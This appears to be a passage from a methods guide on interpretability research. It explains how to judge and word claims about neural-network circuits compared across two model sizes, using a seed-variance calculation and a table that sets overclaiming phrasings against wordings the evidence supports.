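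If the smaller model has released seeds, the researcher can also check whether the larger model falls outside their range. Suppose ten small models have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log circuit size. A single large model would have to differ from their average by more than

2.26 × 0.3 × √(1 + 1/10) = 0.71

or a factor of two, before the difference exceeded what one would expect from another seed of the small model. This is a real improvement over comparing one model with one other, but it assumes that seeds vary about as much at the larger size. It also can't show what happens at any third size.

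Rivière and Trott describe their main analyses as covering "two model instances", a good phrase because it keeps attention on the particular models. Phrases such as "with scale", "as models grow" and "emerges at" describe a trend. The table lists alternative wordings for some common results.

| Result from two models | Wording that claims too much | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The larger model's circuit has fewer heads | "The circuit becomes more concentrated with scale" | "The circuit has fewer heads in this 1.4B model than in this 160M model" |
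| Both models use the same head types | "The circuit is scale-invariant" | "Both models use these head types for this task" |
| The researcher finds a mechanism only in the larger model | "The mechanism emerges with scale" | "We found the mechanism in the larger model but not in the one smaller model we tested" |
| The difference isn't significant | "Size doesn't affect the circuit" | "We found no difference, but could have missed a twofold one" |

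Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* would classify most circuit studies of one model and one task as "causally suggestive" or "mechanistically supported". It reserves "triangulated" for claims with evidence from several tasks or scales. Finding the same mechanism at a second size could justify the label "triangulated" for the claim that the mechanism exists in both models. A claim about how the mechanism changes with size would still need evidence from more models.
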